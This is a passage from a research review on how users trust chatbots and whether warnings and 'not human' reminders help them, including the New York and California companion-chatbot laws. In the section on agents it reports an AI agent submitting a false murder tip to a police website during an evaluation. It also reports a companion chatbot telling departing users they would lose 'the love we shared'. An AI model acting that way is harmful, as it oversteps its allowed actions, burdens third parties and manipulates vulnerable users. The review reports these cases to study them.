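|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When an answer came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. General suspicion can't account for this, because it would have lowered both. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

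Discrimination started below zero because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Even with sources, participants accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. The sources were also mostly accurate and relevant, which users can't always expect.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't. Part of that gap may exist because careful people click more.

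Some of Theta's wrong explanations also contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million people out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three explanations, so something else about those questions could have caused the difference.

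None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so any answer with one was wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, half of the contradictory answers were right, so noticing a contradiction didn't help people tell whether an answer was right. Whether paying attention to contradictions helps people therefore depends on how often real chatbots contradict themselves when they are right.

A cue can also persuade people more than it should. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians judged whether the sources cited with an AI's answer supported it. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with a physician's first answer.

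| Doctor's view of the sources | Took right advice after a wrong first answer | Took wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 77% | 65% |
| None supported it | 34% | 8% |

Doctors who found a source that supported the advice were much more likely both to correct their own mistakes and to abandon a right answer. The comparison relies on the doctors' own judgements of the sources, which the researchers didn't assign at random, so some of the difference may be due to how plausible the advice already seemed.

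The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested varied from answer to answer, but it marked words to which the model had given a low probability, and a claim containing such words isn't necessarily likely to be false. A word may get a low probability because there are several good ways to phrase the sentence. Highlighting didn't clearly improve discrimination on either task.

### Whether notices lead people to check

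In principle, a general notice could help without identifying the wrong answers if it prompted people to check the chatbot's answers, because a check produces evidence about the particular answer. The notice would have to make people check more often, and the checks would have to catch errors.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by a team from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In the survey, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so a notice that it can make mistakes is not news to most people. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time.

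Survey respondents also highlighted words they liked or disliked in possible notices. They disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check results and give feedback. Such advice is worth testing, but people's preferences don't show which wording works. Someone might dislike a warning because it makes them feel they should do more work.

Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited, and a "Web Search" button appeared with each question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were less likely to visit such sites if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no clear difference.

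Visiting more non-AI websites didn't predict better answers either, although consulting other AI tools did. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, so checking might help more with ordinary facts. But another study, *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), also found no significant link between checking and answering correctly. Participants who used only the chatbot hardly checked its answers.

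Accuracy depends a great deal on which answers people check. The wary user in the earlier example looked up the 35% of answers that seemed most doubtful and reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 90% for accepting everything. Looking up a random 35% and accepting the rest would give only 91.8%. A notice that makes people check more, without helping them choose what to check, would therefore achieve about a third of the gain from checking the most doubtful answers.

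In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the likely consequences of an error. Several skipped checks on simple facts or matters of little personal importance. This approach directs effort to the answers where an error would do the most harm, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong.

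A notice could support that habit by naming what to check, such as the dose of a medicine or whether a cited article exists. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to see the standard notice, a specific one or none, track what they looked up over several weeks, and count how many of the extra checks were on wrong answers.

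## Reminders to people attached to a chatbot

Some people want company from a chatbot more than facts. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. For these users, the relevant message is that a chatbot is not a person and cannot feel. Believing that a chatbot has feelings seems to have little to do with taking its factual advice, but it could affect how attached someone becomes. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require companies to give some users part of this message.

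### What the two laws require

The New York rule is one sentence long and appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025). Its definitions and penalties are in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), and the California law is in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get regular reminders | Anyone in the state who uses an AI companion for personal purposes | Users the company knows are minors |
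| When | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues | At least every three hours if an interaction continues |
| What the reminder must say | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| Rule for other users | None needed, since the rule covers everyone | A notice only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human |
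| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Both laws also require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

Neither law requires companies to say that a chatbot cannot feel. A separate New York bill, New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have added the sentence "It is unable to feel human emotion". Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, an interview published by Michigan State University, describes similar wording as part of New York's law, but the enacted text doesn't contain it. Someone who believes their companion is a conscious machine can therefore agree with New York's notice without changing that belief.

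Many users will rarely see the three-hour reminder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the bill for lawmakers, cites an estimate that the average user of Character.AI, a popular companion service, spends about two hours a day on it. In New York, someone with that usage would get the daily notice but not the three-hour one.

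Some people attached to a chatbot may not get a notice. In the British survey, 68% of people who had used AI for companionship or support had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. New York's law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it might not cover some general-purpose chatbots. California's definition is broader, covering chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs", with exceptions such as customer service bots.

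### Why lawmakers wanted reminders

Kristen Gonzalez, the state senator behind New York's rule, wanted to protect vulnerable people who turn to chatbots for basic social contact. In *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025), she contrasts digital companionship with direct support from real people users can trust.

A California bill, in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered, would have given every chatbot user a reminder every three hours. Technology trade groups objected that a 2018 law already made bots identify themselves, and that people are unlikely to mistake a general-purpose chatbot for a human. The committee replied that the bill was about emotional entanglement as well as deception, and pointed to a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT after asking it to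 act like a neglectful boyfriend.

The committee's reply makes the reminders harder to justify. Telling people that a chatbot isn't human is an obvious remedy for deception. But if people become attached to a chatbot they already know is a machine, lawmakers need another reason to think that reminding them will help.

The final California law requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. An unusually vulnerable adult who has come to believe this may therefore get no notice if most people would not.

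### Attached people who already know

Most people seem to know that they are talking to a chatbot. In the persuasion experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of participants who saw no AI label still said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The study was short, though, and its participants had not spent months with a companion chatbot.

Research suggests that many companion chatbot users know they are talking to a machine. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that users of Replika, a companion app, remained aware that people had built it, yet most described emotional connections at least as strong as those with humans. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that people attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were with a machine.

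People can know that a chatbot is artificial and still be unsure what it is. The Replika users were ambivalent about its nature, and some felt morally responsible towards it whether or not they thought it had human abilities. The studies also can't show how many users are confused, because the participants chose to describe their relationships. Someone who is confused about what the chatbot is may be less likely to volunteer for an interview.

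### Findings and predictions in the case against reminders

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that compulsory reminders might do nothing, or do harm. They combined findings from earlier research with predictions about what reminders would do, and did not run a trial. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley's interview with Campos-Castillo set out the argument.

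| Finding they cite | Prediction they make | What a trial would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| People in relationships with chatbots know they aren't human, and become attached anyway | Reminders will do little to prevent attachment | That people shown reminders become just as attached as people who aren't |
| People confide in chatbots because chatbots won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer | Reminders may strengthen attachment | That people confide more after a reminder |
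| Some users feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it isn't human | Reminders may deepen distress in isolated people, and in extreme cases lead to suicidal thoughts | That reminders cause distress, and in whom |

The first prediction has the best support. If someone became attached while knowing that the chatbot was a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to detach. The prediction about confiding is more doubtful, because people who know that a chatbot isn't human already have that reason to confide in it. A notice could encourage them only by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment.

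A notice could cause distress in the same way, and there is some evidence that knowing a chatbot isn't real can hurt. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by Character.AI users, about a fifth of which showed emotional attachment. In one case, a chatbot's claims to be "real" made the user want this to be true, and knowing that it wasn't distressed them. But the chatbot's claims were part of the problem, and an earlier reminder might have prevented it. The prediction about suicidal thoughts relies on a few individual deaths, which can't show what effect a reminder would have had. It is a reason to design and test reminders carefully, but it can't be used to estimate the risk.

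Campos-Castillo told Higley that there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. There is also no clear evidence that they fail. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and want researchers to find out when companies should and shouldn't send them.

### People who are confused or whose beliefs are drifting

The strongest argument for reminders is that some people don't know that chatbots aren't real, or stop being sure. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted to chatbots. Karen Shen, the study's first author, says that some users "don't know that AI chatbots are not real because they're so convincing". The researchers suggest that reminders within the chat could help, but they didn't test any.

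A person's beliefs might also change as they use a chatbot. Dohnány et al. propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's own biases can amplify each other, reinforcing harmful beliefs in vulnerable people as the relationship seems to deepen and they become more isolated. An early enough reminder could interrupt this cycle. Someone who knew on the first day that a chatbot was a program might still benefit from hearing it again after three months of daily conversation.

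Whether a reminder does more good than harm depends on how many people are confused. Suppose that 98% of companion users know they are talking to a machine, as in the persuasion experiment. A notice shown to 1,000 users would then tell at most 20 of them something new. If it slightly upset the other 980, the average benefit to the 20 would have to be 49 times the average harm to the 980 for the notice to do as much good as harm. That is possible if the notice prevents a crisis and only briefly irritates the others, but much less likely if many of the others are isolated people whom it makes lonelier.

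Reminding people that a chatbot is not human may also fail to address the belief that is changing. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 people recruited at a university in Singapore spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and another five days keeping a journal. They rated the technology as more empathetic and more lifelike after the conversations than after the journaling, but not as more humanlike. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may come to see a chatbot as a separate kind of living thing. The study was small and had no baseline measurements, so it can't show how far anyone's beliefs moved. But a person who saw a chatbot this way could agree with the reminder "you are not communicating with a human" and still think of the chatbot as alive.

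### The closest experiments

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested something close to "it cannot feel". They recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum to talk for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a Replika companion. Before the conversation, each participant read one of two randomly assigned descriptions. One described Jackie as simulating social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it", and the other as having a warm personality based on a deep mind and emotion.

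People were generally sceptical of Jackie as a companion. Those who read that Jackie had a mind were somewhat less sceptical about feeling in tune with it, but no more likely to think it could inspire or improve them. People who believed before the conversation that AI can feel also saw more potential for feeling in tune with it. This suggests that telling people "it cannot feel" at least addresses a belief connected to companionship.

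However, Banks and Li had no comparison group that read neither description, so the difference may have arisen because the favourable description encouraged people, not because the deflationary one put them off, as with the companion and machine videos in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The deflationary description also said that Jackie would "draw from a database", which is the most common misconception about chatbots. The participants were meeting Jackie for the first time, so the results don't show how a reminder would affect someone who has relied on a companion for a year.

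The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how attachment can grow among people who have agreed to talk to an AI, though it didn't test reminders. In the main trial, the same 2,028 British adults had conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers altered a language model's internal workings to create relationship-seeking versions, which joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences, and relationship-avoiding versions. On 100-point scales, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt about 10 points better understood than people who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones.

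None of those conversations lasted close to three hours. The chatbot's behaviour changed how attached people became, so rules about behaviour might do more than a notice. The UBC researchers describe a Character.AI message warning users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared". Messages like that work against a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. The committee's version of the California bill would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but the final law doesn't include this.

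Companies can still improve the timing and wording of reminders. New York requires one at least every three hours, so a company could send it earlier, during a conversation about cooking, to avoid interrupting one about a bereavement. UW-Milwaukee reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. The law doesn't prescribe exact words, so a company could add a suggestion to call a friend. In the UBC study, building real-world relationships helped emotionally attached users most in reducing their dependence.

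### Whether to correct the belief

A stronger reminder would say that the chatbot isn't conscious. Whether that would be good for the user depends partly on what the belief does for them. Peters approaches this through "epistemic innocence", a concept from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives the person a significant epistemic benefit, meaning that it helps them gain or keep knowledge and understanding.
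2. No less irrational belief is available to them that would give the same benefit.

A person may be unable to adopt a better belief because they cannot stop holding their current one, because giving it up would hurt too much, or because the alternative makes no sense to them.

A housebound widower might tell a companion chatbot about his life every evening. If he believes that it understands him, he may keep telling his story, which could help him preserve his memories and his sense of who he is. He might lose that help if he stopped believing. Peters argues that such a belief can be innocent even when it is a delusion, but also warns that the harms of delusions may vastly outweigh their benefits.

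A newcomer to chatbots can be innocent for a different reason. Peters describes users who can't imagine how a machine without consciousness could talk so well, and so can't make sense of an expert's claim that it isn't conscious. A bare notice would probably fail with them too. An explanation of how a program learns to continue text might work better, because it offers another account of why the chatbot sounds human. Peters doesn't excuse people who could easily accept that the chatbot has no feelings but ignore the evidence because believing otherwise is more fun. Peters also doesn't excuse engineers who know how chatbots work and have access to the evidence.

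Innocence in this sense mainly concerns blame, and a person can be blameless for a belief but still better off without it. Peters therefore weighs the belief's practical benefits and harms separately. In one study of Replika users, those who saw their chatbots as more conscious also reported more benefits for their mood, self-esteem and relationships. But people who enjoy a chatbot may describe it more generously, and Peters accepts that users don't always need the belief to get the benefits. The fact that some users are attached to companions they know are artificial also supports this. As for harms, some companion users lost interest in socializing with people. Kirk and colleagues also found that four weeks of regular conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health.

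The case for leaving the belief alone is therefore weak as a general rule, but stronger for an isolated person who has little else to rely on. Sending every user the same notice ignores that difference. For people with delusions, Peters recommends referral to mental-health professionals. Someone with delusions may dismiss a notice as something the company would say anyway. The crisis referrals in both laws at least respond to something the user has said, whereas the three-hour reminder depends only on elapsed time.

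## What happens as people gain experience

Critics of the "just predict words" message predict that people who hear it will first become complacent and later feel misled. Nobody seems to have tested this by following people through weeks of ordinary chatbot use after they hear the message. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* calls for research on how repeated use, software updates and teaching change people's trust over time. The evidence so far is indirect, and suggests that people readily accept wrong answers without having heard any such message, and that someone who expects little of a system can end up liking it more than someone who expected a lot.

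Most research on trust in AI would miss a gradual change. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, and two measured only behaviour. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026) notes that researchers often measure trust just once, at the end of a session. Over several months, someone could become careless about checking a chatbot's answers and still give the same reply on a questionnaire.

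### Accepting answers that are usually wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how weak people's vigilance can be. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Some participants had access to its answers, and the rest had no AI.

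Participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for those who had it. In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while answering "I don't know" didn't change their pay.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
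|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives an overall accuracy of 16% for people who had both AI and payments, which matches the average of the three experiments. The article also reports that access to AI cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%, the largest fall in any of the five experiments. In the others, unpaid participants without AI answered "I don't know" between 17% and 36% of the time.

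Participants who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the Experiment 2 conditions without payment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people who didn't have the AI.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Experiment 3, it reduced how often they asked for the AI's answer from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six, but they still lost money by following it. In Experiment 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, paid participants were wrong 79% of the time with AI and 34% of the time without. On those averages, a participant would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and 4 cents without, compared with nothing for someone who answered "I don't know" every time.

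The researchers varied only access to the AI and payment, not whether people were told that the model just predicts words, so these results aren't evidence about deflationary messages. The size of the drop in accuracy also depends on the AI being wrong almost every time. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Access to one of those models might therefore have raised people's scores, in which case it would have been mostly sensible to stop answering "I don't know".

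Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three reasons why people stopped saying "I don't know". They may have trusted the AI, felt they had less to lose by answering when an answer was already in front of them, or taken the AI's fluency as a sign that the question was settled. Telling people that chatbots "just predict words" might reduce their trust, and warning them that wrong answers can be well written might weaken the effect of fluency. Neither would change how easy it is to copy an answer already on the screen. The researchers leave open whether teaching people how and when chatbots fail would help.

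### What people can learn from using a chatbot

Experience could make people more careful if they found out which answers were wrong. Participants in the study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming never found out, and they were no less willing to switch to the advice after 40 questions. But feedback may not be enough. In one experiment from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants received payment and feedback on each question, and faulty AI advice still lowered their accuracy.

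Ordinary users get much patchier feedback, and an invented example shows why that matters. Two people use a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. One has heard that chatbots are mere autocomplete and expects half of the answers to be right. The other expects 95%. Each holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers, and then averages in what they see:

**New expectation = (10e + r) / (10 + n)**

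Here e is the starting expectation, n is the number of new answers, and r is the number of those that seem right.

| Starting expectation | Errors the person notices | Expectation after 20 answers | Expectation after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 76.7% | 86.4% |
| 95% | All | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 50% | One in five | 82.0% | 93.6% |
| 95% | One in five | 97.0% | 97.7% |

If both people notice every error, the gap between their estimates shrinks from 45 points to about 4 after 100 answers, and both estimates approach the true figure. If they notice only one error in five, the chatbot seems to be right 98% of the time, so both end up overestimating its accuracy, including the person who heard the deflationary message. That person has become complacent through use, after the message's effect wore off, and has had no reason to feel disillusioned with the chatbot.

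Some evidence suggests that experience outweighs a description. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust in it, but significantly less once they had seen its actual accuracy. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, eight answers from an unreliable chatbot shifted opinions of LLMs about as much as a video had.

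People who use chatbots more tend to trust them more. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found this among university students, although being familiar with ChatGPT did not predict trust. The study can't show whether good results built the frequent users' confidence or confident students chose to use ChatGPT more often.

In records of real conversations, Biswas and Lin examined about 369,000 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them. These checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations, but questioning one answer seemed to do little to make a user question the next. The conversations averaged only five exchanges, so people might still develop a habit of checking over months of use.

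Practice with a chatbot may not make people better at catching its errors. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, told MIT News that people who delegate their thinking are "not going to get better at that particular brand of problem-solving". Someone who has a chatbot write every spreadsheet formula gets little practice at the skill needed to notice a wrong one.

American surveys show that use of AI has grown while wariness has stayed level or increased, so the public doesn't seem to be growing complacent. But the surveys didn't record who had been told that chatbots "just predict words", and a wary person can still copy an answer without checking it.

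### Doubting answers and underestimating agents

The other kind of complacency is dismissing the technology as too limited to matter. This is different from doubting a chatbot's answers, because a person can distrust everything a chatbot says about tax and still have an accurate idea of what AI systems can do.

The difference matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. An agent can run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to type words into a form. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. The model still only produces text, but that text can change something without anyone reading it first.

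Anthropic had a Claude model invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. In July 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them in October, when they found the tip marked as spam in the site's records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases Anthropic had found had minimal real-world impact.

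"It only produces text" is accurate about the model in this incident but leaves out the software that submitted the form. A detective might well have doubted the tip, but it entered the police records before any detective could read it, and investigators would have had to spend time on it if it had reached them.

A tendency to make things up is also a reason to be more careful with an agent. A shop owner might never trust a chatbot's sales figures but let an agent answer customers' emails because it's "just autocomplete". If the agent invents a refund policy, customers may act on it before the owner sees the message. A warning that chatbots invent things would have helped the owner limit the agent's access, which might have seemed harmless because of the claim that chatbots are mere autocomplete.

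The incident doesn't show how many people think like this owner, or whether deflationary messages encourage them to. The description and teaching experiments don't settle whether such messages reduce concern about AI's risks, because they focused on beliefs about chatbots, trust, and what people did with the output. In a study by Tully and colleagues, people who knew less about AI rated its abilities lower but feared its effects on humanity more. If fear doesn't depend simply on how capable people think AI is, a message could make AI seem less capable without making anyone less worried. To find out, researchers would need to ask about concern separately, and about agents as well as chatbots.

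### Low expectations and a capable system

The predicted disillusionment begins when a system does better than people had been told it would. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how this affects people's opinion of the system. They told participants that a travel-booking bot was modelled after a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and gave a fifth group no description. Everyone then used the bot to choose flights and a hotel for a trip from Montreal. The bot's replies were actually typed by a trained customer-support worker who didn't know which description the participant had read.

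The researchers analysed the results of 140 people, leaving out 13 who suspected the bot was human. The table combines the two descriptions that suggested low competence, and also the two that suggested high competence.

| Average rating (1–5) | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

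People who had expected less of the bot ended up with a higher opinion of it than people who had expected more. Their usability rating rose by 1.6 points after they used it, compared with 0.5 points for the others. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, the idea that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. In a second study, the more competent the bot's description made it sound, the less willing people were to adopt it.

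The contrast between low expectations and good performance could produce the rebound that critics predict. Someone who simply updated their expectations, as in the invented example, would raise their opinion of the chatbot towards its apparent accuracy but not above it. A pleasant surprise could push their opinion higher than that. But people who favour deflationary messages can also cite this evidence, because the participants who expected little and then used a capable bot were the most satisfied.

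The experiment has important limits as evidence about chatbots. Calling a bot a toddler lowers expectations without explaining anything, and many deflationists would reject the comparison to a human. Participants used the bot in a single session, and the study took about 15 minutes on average. They rated how usable the bot was and whether they would use it again, so the results don't show whether they would have believed a wrong answer. If a pleasant surprise makes people less careful, lowering their expectations first could increase over-reliance.

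Low expectations can also stop people from gaining any experience. In a third study, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more inclined to try a system when its description suggested it was competent. Someone who hears that chatbots are useless may never try one and so never learn that the description was wrong.

Expectations sometimes shape an experience instead of contrasting with it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people with high expectations of an adaptive AI system judged their performance with it more favourably, although the system didn't function. The results probably differ from those of the travel study partly because participants in that study could see whether the bot found them a suitable hotel, while a system that supposedly adapts in the background gives people little to check. Chatbot answers also vary in how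 easy they are to check. A programmer soon learns whether repaired code runs, but someone who asks about medieval trade may never learn whether the answer was right. A description of the chatbot could therefore influence the person asking about trade for longer.

Early expectations can also influence people beyond one session. Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which people's expectations of a service still affected their opinion of it after weeks of use.

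### High expectations and visible errors

Supporters of deflationary messages worry more about people who expect too much and then see a chatbot fail. Older research shows that this can put people off. Khadpe and colleagues describe interviews with users of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. These users had repeatedly run into the assistants' limits and ended up using them only for simple tasks. The interviews couldn't show how much disappointed expectations contributed to this, since the assistants couldn't do much more.

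Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a form of under-reliance. In the most extreme case, one bad answer could make someone stop using a chatbot that is usually right.

The kind of error people expect matters as well as the number. According to *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), Kocielnik and colleagues (2019) studied an AI system that detected meeting requests and was right only half the time. Users who expected it to raise fewer false alarms thought it less accurate, and accepted it less, than users who expected it to miss fewer requests. A false alarm may be easier to forgive because the user can see and delete it, whereas a missed request can mean a missed meeting. Telling people only that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't prepare them for a particular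 kind of mistake.

Telling people to expect little might soften their disappointment, but making them dislike AI in general could worsen it. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, found that unmet expectations easily led to distrust, frustration and abandonment of a system, especially among people who already had a negative attitude to AI. A message that lowers expectations of one task, such as finding references, may therefore affect people differently from one that encourages contempt for the whole technology. The review covers systems used in specialized workplaces, so this difference would still need to be tested with chatbots.

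Mou and colleagues provide newer evidence on how trust changes after a chatbot fails. They recruited 132 students at a university in Shanghai to play an investment game with Tobi, a supposed chatbot that was really a research assistant working from a script. In each of seven rounds, the students received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to let Tobi invest. Tobi spoke to about half of the students as an equal, calling them "friend", and to the others in formal language, calling them "master". The researchers had arranged for the investments to lose money in rounds four and six.

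Students trusted the friendly Tobi with more coins, and their investments stayed steadier after the losses. The relationship seems to have reduced the effect of the losses on trust, although Mou and colleagues had expected the friendly version's failures to damage trust more, because people might take them as a betrayal.

This complicates the case for telling people that a chatbot is not their friend. If the message weakened the relationship, people might lose trust faster after an error. That would help them if the chatbot kept making errors, but it could make them too distrustful of one that was usually reliable. The game can't show which students were wiser, because the losses came at fixed points whatever they invested. No student received a deflationary message, and seven rounds in one sitting are very different from months of use. Still, the results suggest that errors alone may not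 correct people's trust in a chatbot they like.

### Losing trust in the speaker

The most serious part of the critics' prediction is that people will stop believing the scientists and teachers who downplayed chatbots. The experiments on expectations and trust repair don't test this. Khadpe and colleagues, for example, asked participants what they thought of the bot, but not what they thought of whoever had compared it to a toddler.

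In their summary of research on trust between people, Mou and colleagues distinguish failures of competence, such as being unable to do something, from failures of integrity, such as deliberate dishonesty. Apologies usually help after a failure of competence but can backfire after a failure of integrity. A failure of competence in one area can also make people doubt someone's integrity in another.

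Applying this to experts on AI is an inference from a different field. If something like the Navier–Stokes proof contradicts what a lecturer said about chatbots, students who think the lecturer made a mistake might accept a correction. Those who think the lecturer knew the claim was false and was trying to put them off might reject the correction as well as the original claim.

A speaker can reduce this risk by saying what the evidence covered and when it was gathered. "The models we tested in March got half of these questions wrong" remains true even if a later model gets them all right, so listeners have less reason to feel deceived. They can also tell from the date that the figure may become outdated, which they can't tell from "it just predicts words."
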